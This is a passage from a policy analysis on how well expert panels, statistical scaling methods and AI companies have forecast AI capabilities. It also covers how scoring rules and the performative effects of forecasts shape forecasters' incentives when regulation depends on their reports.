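The Forecasting Research Institute now runs something close to the named panel in version 3. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly surveys, which began in June 2025 and cover 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The institute chose prominent experts of the kind policymakers would be likely to consult.

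For most quantities, panelists give a median and a range they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. They also explain their reasoning, and the first surveys took experts a median of 44 minutes each. When Murphy and colleagues combined the answers, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A single median shows neither, and a regulator that invited a different selection of these experts could get a noticeably different number.

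So far, the panel's benchmark forecasts have been much too low. In 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of at least 90%. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, went out of date even faster. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute reported these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

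The jump to 33% was less dramatic than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together had solved three different ones.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. This horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because the model has to succeed more often. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.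 That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was close to the other two.

These forecasts resemble an extension of the older, slower trend, since growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Todd says he made a similar mistake in his early forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the two trends.

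The error in the May forecasts is now harder to measure exactly. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had not published 80% horizons for several newer models as of October. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, but that is a 50% horizon on a new set of tasks. If the 80% horizon kept growing from its May value at the old rate, it would reach about 7 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 14. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

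In the same survey, the median forecasts for when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Extrapolating from the May result gives early 2027 on the old trend and October 2026 on the faster one.

The advice to follow the trend is incomplete because a regulator would also have to decide which years count as the trend, and in this calculation that choice doubles the answer.

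The largest surprise came in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. Victoria Bazir's summary of the results puts the figure for 2030 at 20%.

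In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step of that proof with several proof-checking programs.

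Given this event, the panel's 2040 forecast gets a good Brier score of 0.16, while its 2030 forecast gets a poor one of 0.64. The 2030 forecast matters far more for a trigger with a lead time of a year or two. Other forecasters were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

Metaculus forecasters, who could update their predictions continuously, also failed to anticipate when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that their forecast was around 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s in July. He acknowledges that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still far from 2026.

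Whether a result counts can depend on how the question is worded. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann result does not resolve this question because Alpöge guided Claude and released the proof as computer code, but it does count as substantial help under the panel's wording.

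The panel's estimate of AI's future importance has risen only modestly since 2025. The institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey came before the year's major results in mathematics.

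### Two biology studies that point in opposite directions

In the first study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert estimated the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

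Most survey participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030. But in April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched it. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also reached a second capability from the survey, strong performance on long questions about making biological threats.

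The condition for the higher estimate had therefore come true years early, but the risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now. Most of the experts expected this capability in the 2030s, and they may have assumed that a model able to pass the test would also be able to do many other things. The test may instead have been easier for AI than they thought. The result in 2028 will not settle which estimate is right, since a year without such an epidemic is very likely under both.

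The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

In the second study, forecasters made the opposite error. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The table shows the share of novices they expected to complete all three core tasks.

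| | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial had about four successes with AI and five without. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but four is far below the roughly 21 successes that a 27% success rate would have produced.

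Superforecasters' forecasts were the closest this time, after being the least accurate on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. Expecting less from AI would explain both results, since it makes forecasts less accurate when progress is fast and more accurate when a tool turns out to be of little use. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are noisy. None of their tests of these differences was statistically significant, although the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of random resamples.

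The most important figure for the rule on biological weapons is uplift, the difference AI makes. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. In percentage points, the virologists expected a slightly larger gain, 10 compared with 8. A scoring rule for forecasts of uplift would need to specify whether it measures the relative increase or the gain in percentage points.

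The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can give good written answers. In the trial, inexperienced participants had to ask the right questions, understand the answers and carry out delicate work by hand.

The trial also used AI models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Both predictions are close to the one result they had seen. They could prove too low, as the FrontierMath forecasts did, if the models' new abilities help in the laboratory.

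### Whether test scores and real-world effects diverge

Forecasters have often underestimated test scores, partly because many expect a score to rise by about the same number of points each year. Todd, who says he made this mistake, explains that under a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and then expects a rise from 10% to 12% will guess far too low. Scores cannot keep doubling near the top of the scale, however, and the main overestimates were on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already above 70%.

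Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue, although the laboratory trial might suggest that they overestimate real-world effects. The people in the AI Digest survey were unusually optimistic about AI, but they predicted only about half of what the companies earned. In another forecast that Todd reports, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

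Forecasts have been too low for spending on AI and its use at work, about right so far for its effect on the wider economy, and too high for public concern about AI and for how much it helps novices with laboratory work. Part of the reason is probably that customers can pay for a better model the day it comes out, while novices have to turn its advice into physical work and employers need time to reorganize jobs around it. Too few forecasts of real-world effects have been resolved to be sure.

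Recent tests also show that AI models with high scores can still fall short on useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, and the six included the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities.

METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

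Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's time horizons are far longer on benchmarks than on work inside companies. He compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how well AI completes tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend partly on his method, which estimates the benchmark horizons from models' overall capability scores instead of using METR's direct measurements. Tasks inside a company may also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down for the model. Still, a regulator who treated the two kinds of horizon as the same would be badly misled about what AI does at work.

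When a forecast is used to trigger policy, errors about when AI will pass a test can partly cancel out errors about the consequences. For example, a forecaster might predict that AI will pass a virology test in 2032 and that novices will be dangerous as soon as it does. If AI passes the test years earlier, but novices become dangerous only years after that, the predicted date of the danger could be roughly right by luck. A regulator who corrected only the first error, by assuming that AI will reach every test score sooner than forecasters say, would make that date less accurate.

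Forecasters may also overcorrect on their own after a surprise. Mowshowitz reports that in the days after the Riemann announcement, prediction market prices implied a more than 50% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. He thinks the old price was too low and the rise was an overreaction. Any trigger set between those figures would have fired that week because of news about a different problem.

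## What AI companies have predicted about their own models

AI companies know more about their next models than outside forecasters do, because they can train small versions first and see test results before the public does. If this makes their predictions more accurate, regulators have good reason to ask for them. The clearest public case dates from 2023.

### The predictions OpenAI registered for GPT-4

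According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered predictions of how well GPT-4 would write code before it finished training the model, using only information it had before training began. It predicted the model's pass rate on problems from HumanEval, a set that asks for short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work.

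OpenAI had trained smaller models with similar methods, none of which used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Their results roughly fitted this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

C is the compute used in training, E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. The left side is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the left side by 10^k.

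As an invented example, suppose the left side is 2.4 (a typical pass rate of 9%) for a model with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and 1.8 (17%) for one with a thousandth. This tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by 0.75. GPT-4 is three more tenfold increases away, so the forecast is 1.8 × 0.75³, or about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 47%.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It reported that its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that four others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

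The predictions left out the 15 hardest problems. The method averages the logarithms of pass rates, and zero has no finite logarithm, so it can't include a problem that a small model never solves. OpenAI therefore needed problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. This seriously limits the method's use for safety, because small models may completely lack a dangerous capability.

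OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This prediction was highly accurate too, but a regulator can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it can do.

Some tasks did not follow the trend. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Models had done worse on it as they got larger, so extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

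These were real predictions with a clear test, but OpenAI chose the problems, judged the results and published the predictions only after it knew how they turned out. They also covered only one model. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

Neither OpenAI nor its competitors seem to have published a series of this kind since. Meta did forecast the test scores of its Llama 3 models, and Anthropic had forecasts for future models that it kept out of METR's published assessment. But outsiders cannot compile a track record from forecasts that companies keep private or publish along with the results.

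### How well small models predict large ones

Researchers have since tested the approach on many more benchmarks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained 130 models at Apple for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* and found that almost the same formula works for a benchmark's overall accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

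They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These errors are small, but a 6.7-fold step is much shorter than OpenAI's thousandfold one. The largest of Apple's models also used only about 4 × 10²² operations, 1/2,500 of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

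Forecasts are less reliable when they extrapolate across a larger gap in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were useful only when at least one of the smaller models had about a hundredth or more of the target's compute. Even then, the error in the logarithm of the pass rate was about 10%. For a true pass rate of 50%, that means a forecast between 47% and 54%. For a true pass rate of 1%, the forecast could be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.6%, so in relative terms the method is least precise about abilities that are just starting to appear.

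*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that scores on some tasks level off or even fall as models grow. It proposes predicting scores with a neural network that learns from the past scores of open models and assumes no particular formula. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the problem that made OpenAI drop the hardest questions. Researchers give small models enough hints to get some answers right. They measure how scores change with the amount of help and the size of the model, and use this to calculate what a large model would score with no hints. If this works for dangerous capabilities, it would fill the largest gap in the GPT-4 predictions. The method only works if a hint helps a small model in much the same way as extra size would.

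There is also reason for caution about the whole field, because a literature survey described in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that published estimates were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable.

### What happens after the main training run

Most of these formulas predict a model's performance from its pretraining, the main run in which it learns to predict text. This was reasonable in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after the later training that made it a better assistant. Companies now rely much more on later training, in which models practice tasks and get rewards for success, and they let models use more computation when answering.

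Extra computing can turn a rare success into a likely one. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts at coding problems, with an average error of 2.8 points on results they had held back. The formula does not cover a model that spends longer reasoning within a single attempt, or one given weeks of extra training on similar problems.

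A model's results also depend on the software around it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and it solved about 33%. The best public agent built on the same model solved 62.2%. A company could perfectly predict its model's score with its own software and still underestimate what customers will achieve by about 29 points.

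One response is to predict from finished models, whose scores already reflect some of these improvements. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores on common benchmarks across about 100 public models. They used weaker models to work out how scores on simple tests relate to performance as an agent, then precisely predicted how GPT-4 would perform. But GPT-4 already existed, and the method needs the new model's scores on the simple tests. It could therefore save a regulator some expensive testing, but it can't provide a warning before training.

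Pimpale and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of future models from their release dates. They estimated how highly users would rate the best model available on a given date, compared with other models, and then converted that rating into a score. On past data, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted the score directly from the date.

In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026, one for a simple agent and one for the best public agents. The table compares these forecasts with the median forecast from AI Digest's survey and the best scores at the end of 2025.

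| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public agents | Survey median | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical method and the people surveyed made nearly the same mistakes. Their forecasts were too high for software problems and much too low for hacking. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the forecasts didn't account for the extra computing that new models were starting to use.

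### Amodei on AI writing 90% of code

Company leaders also make much less precise predictions in interviews and policy documents. Some of these are forecasts, and others are goals. A company can miss a goal because it changed its plans, so a missed goal is weaker evidence of poor judgment than a failed forecast.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

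He did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, the forecast clearly failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* judged that it was nowhere near coming true. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave the prediction an F when The Information asked about it.

In October 2025, however, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When the interviewer asked whether AI was really writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was "on many teams", but not uniformly.

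The most careful assessment is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Redwood interpreted the forecast generously, as being about Anthropic alone. Partly from conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share might also be close to 90% if it included single-use scripts, but few people would count code that way.

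Amodei gave no probability, so nobody can score his prediction exactly. Redwood Research suggests reading his words as about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42, while a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.04.

He was more wrong about the timing than the direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. "More than 80%" suggests the share was still below 90% eight months after the deadline. The figures outside Anthropic are less certain. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a verdict on the prediction one year on, a commentator guessed that AI was by then writing at least 90% of all new lines of code.

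### Anthropic on powerful AI by early 2027

Four days before Amodei's remark about code, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic used firmer wording in a summary on its website, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the full document, Anthropic also wrote that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

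If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the web summary will be wrong and the statement about the administration will be right. The version with "could" will be almost impossible to prove wrong, because it gives only an earliest date. A regulator scoring Anthropic would have to decide which of the three statements was Anthropic's forecast.

The definition is also open to dispute, because Anthropic named no tests for it and no one to judge whether it has been met. Powerful AI must match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a person can, work alone for days or weeks, and be able to control laboratory and factory equipment. With the Riemann hypothesis proved, someone could argue that AI has met the first condition in mathematics, but that condition covers most disciplines.

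Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposes a test for Anthropic's forecast. It interprets "powerful AI" as AI that could do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at most companies and laboratories, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI is obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put its own probability at 6%.

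It also derived earlier milestones to expect if Anthropic's prediction was right. By September 2026, AI would usually succeed at the company's internal engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months. By December, it would do virtually all the engineering for AI research.

Progress has been slower than this. METR's longest time horizon in November was 27 hours, and Redwood Research halves such figures to estimate performance on real work inside a company. But progress has been faster than the trend behind Redwood Research's doubts, which pointed to an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR's May result had already passed the 80% figure, and its November result, on harder tasks, passed the 50% figure.

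The forecast remains open, although its wording has changed. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Forecasters should update their predictions, but a fair record would score both the 2025 forecast and the new one. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold. This does not settle the forecast, because AI can double the pace of research without being able to do all of it.

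### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive said the company was aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025). The Information gave the second date as March 2028 and described the two dates as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI calls the September 2026 target a goal.

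On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an AI research intern "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) also attributed the result to the company's own metrics.

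By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, based on an AI system's classification of the outcomes. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Whether that counts as an intern depends on how much help an intern may have. "Under human direction" could mean that someone assigns the task, or that someone corrects the work several times a day. The definition also leaves out how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI may well have met a reasonable standard, but it chose the measurements and judged the result.

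There could be a bigger argument over whether the 2028 target has been met. OpenAI describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", while Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions. A system that plans and runs projects but needs a person to approve each one might fit only OpenAI's description.

OpenAI could also miss the date for good reasons. In July and August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it improved security. If longer pauses delayed the automated researcher past March 2028, the delay would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI understands its technology.

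### OpenAI's warning about biological risk

The fastest of these forecasts to come true was about biological weapons. On June 18, 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) stated that the company expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability under its safety policy. A model at this level could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI gave no date or probability. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach this level.

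Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and applied the safeguards for High capability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company applied them as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

The warning came true in the sense that OpenAI soon treated a model as High, but it is unknown whether the model really had the capability. Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models from the same period, did not resolve this.

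OpenAI was probably already testing ChatGPT Agent when it issued the warning. The warning was still useful, because OpenAI was preparing safeguards before it classed any model as High, and outsiders learned a month early that it expected to need them. A regulator would also have wanted to know whether OpenAI thought the chance was 60% or 95%, and how many months it had in mind.

### Whether inside information has helped

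The GPT-4 predictions are the best evidence that inside information helps predict a model's capabilities. OpenAI had results from small models trained with similar methods, and outsiders could not have reproduced those results. However, no outside group predicted the same scores, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from private data and how much from choosing problems that were easy to predict.

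OpenAI also looks better informed than outsiders on biological risk. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey put the chance of a High rating in 2025 at only 30%. But the survey came about six months before OpenAI's warning, and OpenAI assigned the rating itself.

Amodei's forecast about code is evidence for the opposite view. He could have asked for the real figure at any time, yet an outside group seems to have described the state of Anthropic's code more accurately than he did. Redwood Research concludes that people should give little weight to his offhand remarks, but it trusts the precise claims in Anthropic's system cards much more. This record is fairly consistent with Todd's finding that company leaders have been slightly too optimistic, while most outsiders underestimated progress.

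Some company forecasts contain little inside information. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that in 2026 AI might manage tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Anthropic made this forecast by extending METR's public trend, which anyone could have done. The first part has come true on METR's tasks, since METR's figure of 27 hours is more than three working days.

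A fair comparison would need companies and outsiders to answer the same questions on the same day, with probabilities or ranges, and a third party to judge the results. It would also need every prediction a company made, because its leaders choose which ones to make public. The forecasts that Anthropic withheld from METR's report could provide a first test. If a regulator received them under seal, it could score them as the models came out and compare them with outside forecasts published at the time.

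## Why forecasters may shade their answers when a rule depends on them

AI companies may have the best information about their next models, but they also have a lot to lose if a forecast triggers a rule. The Brier score rewards honest reports from forecasters who care only about their score. Forecasters who also care how a regulator will respond may do better by reporting a probability they don't believe.

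*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor planning a ceremony. She will hold it in the park unless the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. If the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain. An AI company whose forecast could trigger a policy has a similar conflict of interest, though it will usually want the forecast to be low.

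### What it takes to keep a company honest

Suppose a company believes its next model has a 60% chance of passing a test of dangerous capability. A rule takes effect if the company reports a chance of 50% or more, and complying would cost it K. Once the result is known, the regulator charges the company S times its Brier score.

On average, reporting r instead of the true belief q raises that charge by S(q − r)². Reporting 49% instead of 60% therefore costs the company 0.0121·S on average and saves it K, so the company does better by reporting honestly only if S is more than about 83·K.

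If K is $10 million, S has to be at least $826 million. Even an honest company would then pay $132 million if the model passed the test and $297 million if it failed, or about $198 million on average, which is 20 times what the rule costs. The regulator could refund a fixed $198 million in advance without changing the incentive, but the company would still pay $165 million more if the model failed than if it passed.

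For the largest companies, S would have to be unrealistically high. For example, if a rule cost Anthropic 1% of the roughly $65 billion a year it was earning in September 2026, S would have to be about $54 billion.

More generally, a company whose belief q is above the threshold t does best, if it lies at all, by reporting a number just below t. This costs it almost S(q − t)², so it will be honest only if:

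S > K/(q − t)²

| Company's belief, with the threshold at 50% | S needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.25·K |
| 70% | 25·K |
| 60% | 100·K |
| 55% | 400·K |
| 51% | 10,000·K |

The figure for 60% is higher than 83·K because the company can report 49.9% instead of 49%. As q approaches t, the required S grows without limit, so no scoring rule of this kind can ensure that every company reports honestly.

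But a lie does the least harm when the company's true belief is close to the threshold. Boutilier assumes that the decision maker would be equally happy with either choice at the threshold. If so, a company that believes 51% and reports 49% changes the decision but does the public little harm. The regulator should worry more about a company that believes 80% and reports 49%, and an S of about 11·K would prevent that lie.

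A track record would be unlikely to expose the lie. Showing that someone who says 49% is less accurate than someone who correctly says 60% would take about 317 independent questions, by the formula for comparing two forecasters. The company could also answer honestly whenever no rule was at stake. A regulator might notice many reports of 48% and 49%, but the company could avoid suspicion by reporting 45%, and would lose 0.0225·S on average by doing so.

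### Reasons to exaggerate

Some forecasters will want the rule to take effect. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% can trigger the rule by reporting 50%, and loses only 0.01·S on average by doing so.

A company that already has the safeguards a rule would require might shade its forecasts upward, because its competitors would then bear most of the cost. Optimistic forecasts also attract funding and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND.

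Anthropic has both kinds of motive. The forecast behind its November determination could help it sell shares and win the speed limits that its chief executive wants. The forecast may still have been sincere, but a regulator should not assume that a company's warning is honest just because it seems to go against the company's interests.

Outside panelists can have strong views about regulation too. If the rule uses the average of 20 forecasts, one panelist who reports 100% instead of 40% raises the average by three percentage points. Using the median would limit the effect of one panelist, but not of a large group that wants the same rule.

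A company's reasons to exaggerate its forecasts may partly offset its reasons to understate them, but a regulator can't know by how much. The regulator could at least compare what the company tells it with what the company tells investors.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even a forecaster with no stake in the decision may do best by misreporting. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event. Forecast triggers are designed so that it does.

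Suppose a panel believes that the chance of a major AI-assisted attack next year is 40% without safeguards and 5% with them, and a rule requires safeguards if the panel's forecast reaches 30%. The panel reports 40%, companies add the safeguards, and there is probably no attack. The panel's expected Brier score is 0.17, while that of a commentator who dismissed the danger and said 5% is 0.05 (lower is better). The panel's track record therefore looks worse than the commentator's, even though its warning may have prevented an attack.

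The panel could not have given a correct number, because any forecast of 30% or more lowers the chance to 5% and any forecast below 30% leaves it at 40%. The panel gets its best average score, 0.11, by reporting exactly 30%. A panel that thought the chance without safeguards was 90% would also report 30%, so the regulator could not tell from the forecast whether the panel believed that chance was 40% or 90%.

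In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study forecasts that influence the events they predict. They treat a report as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. At least one honest report always exists if small changes in the forecast have only small effects on the outcome. But they prove that the report with the best expected score is generally not honest.

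Suppose a panel forecasts the chance of an attack, and safeguards get stronger as its forecast rises, so that the chance falls steadily from 40% after a forecast of 0% to 5% after a forecast of 100%. The honest forecast is 29.6%, because issuing it makes the chance 29.6%. But the panel gets its best expected Brier score by reporting 33.8%, which is less accurate but lowers the chance to 28.2% and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

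In this case, the error makes the public slightly safer. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes its estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, and customers react to the number. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected score, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, which is better for the bank.

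Forecasts of technology can also bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that a dangerous capability is near could encourage companies to race to develop it.

The errors can be large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 situations with five possible outcomes and linear effects, and the best-scoring report was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, but a forecaster might then have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily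 small error.

Chan (2022) is more optimistic. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, he adds audits to his model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues note that his analysis covers only yes-or-no predictions, under particular assumptions about how forecasts influence events.

Rules can avoid much of this problem by using forecasts of capabilities instead of harm, as version 3 does. Restricting access to a model and protecting its weights may prevent an attack, but the model can still pass a capability test. The problem remains if a rule pauses development, because the model that would have passed may never be built.

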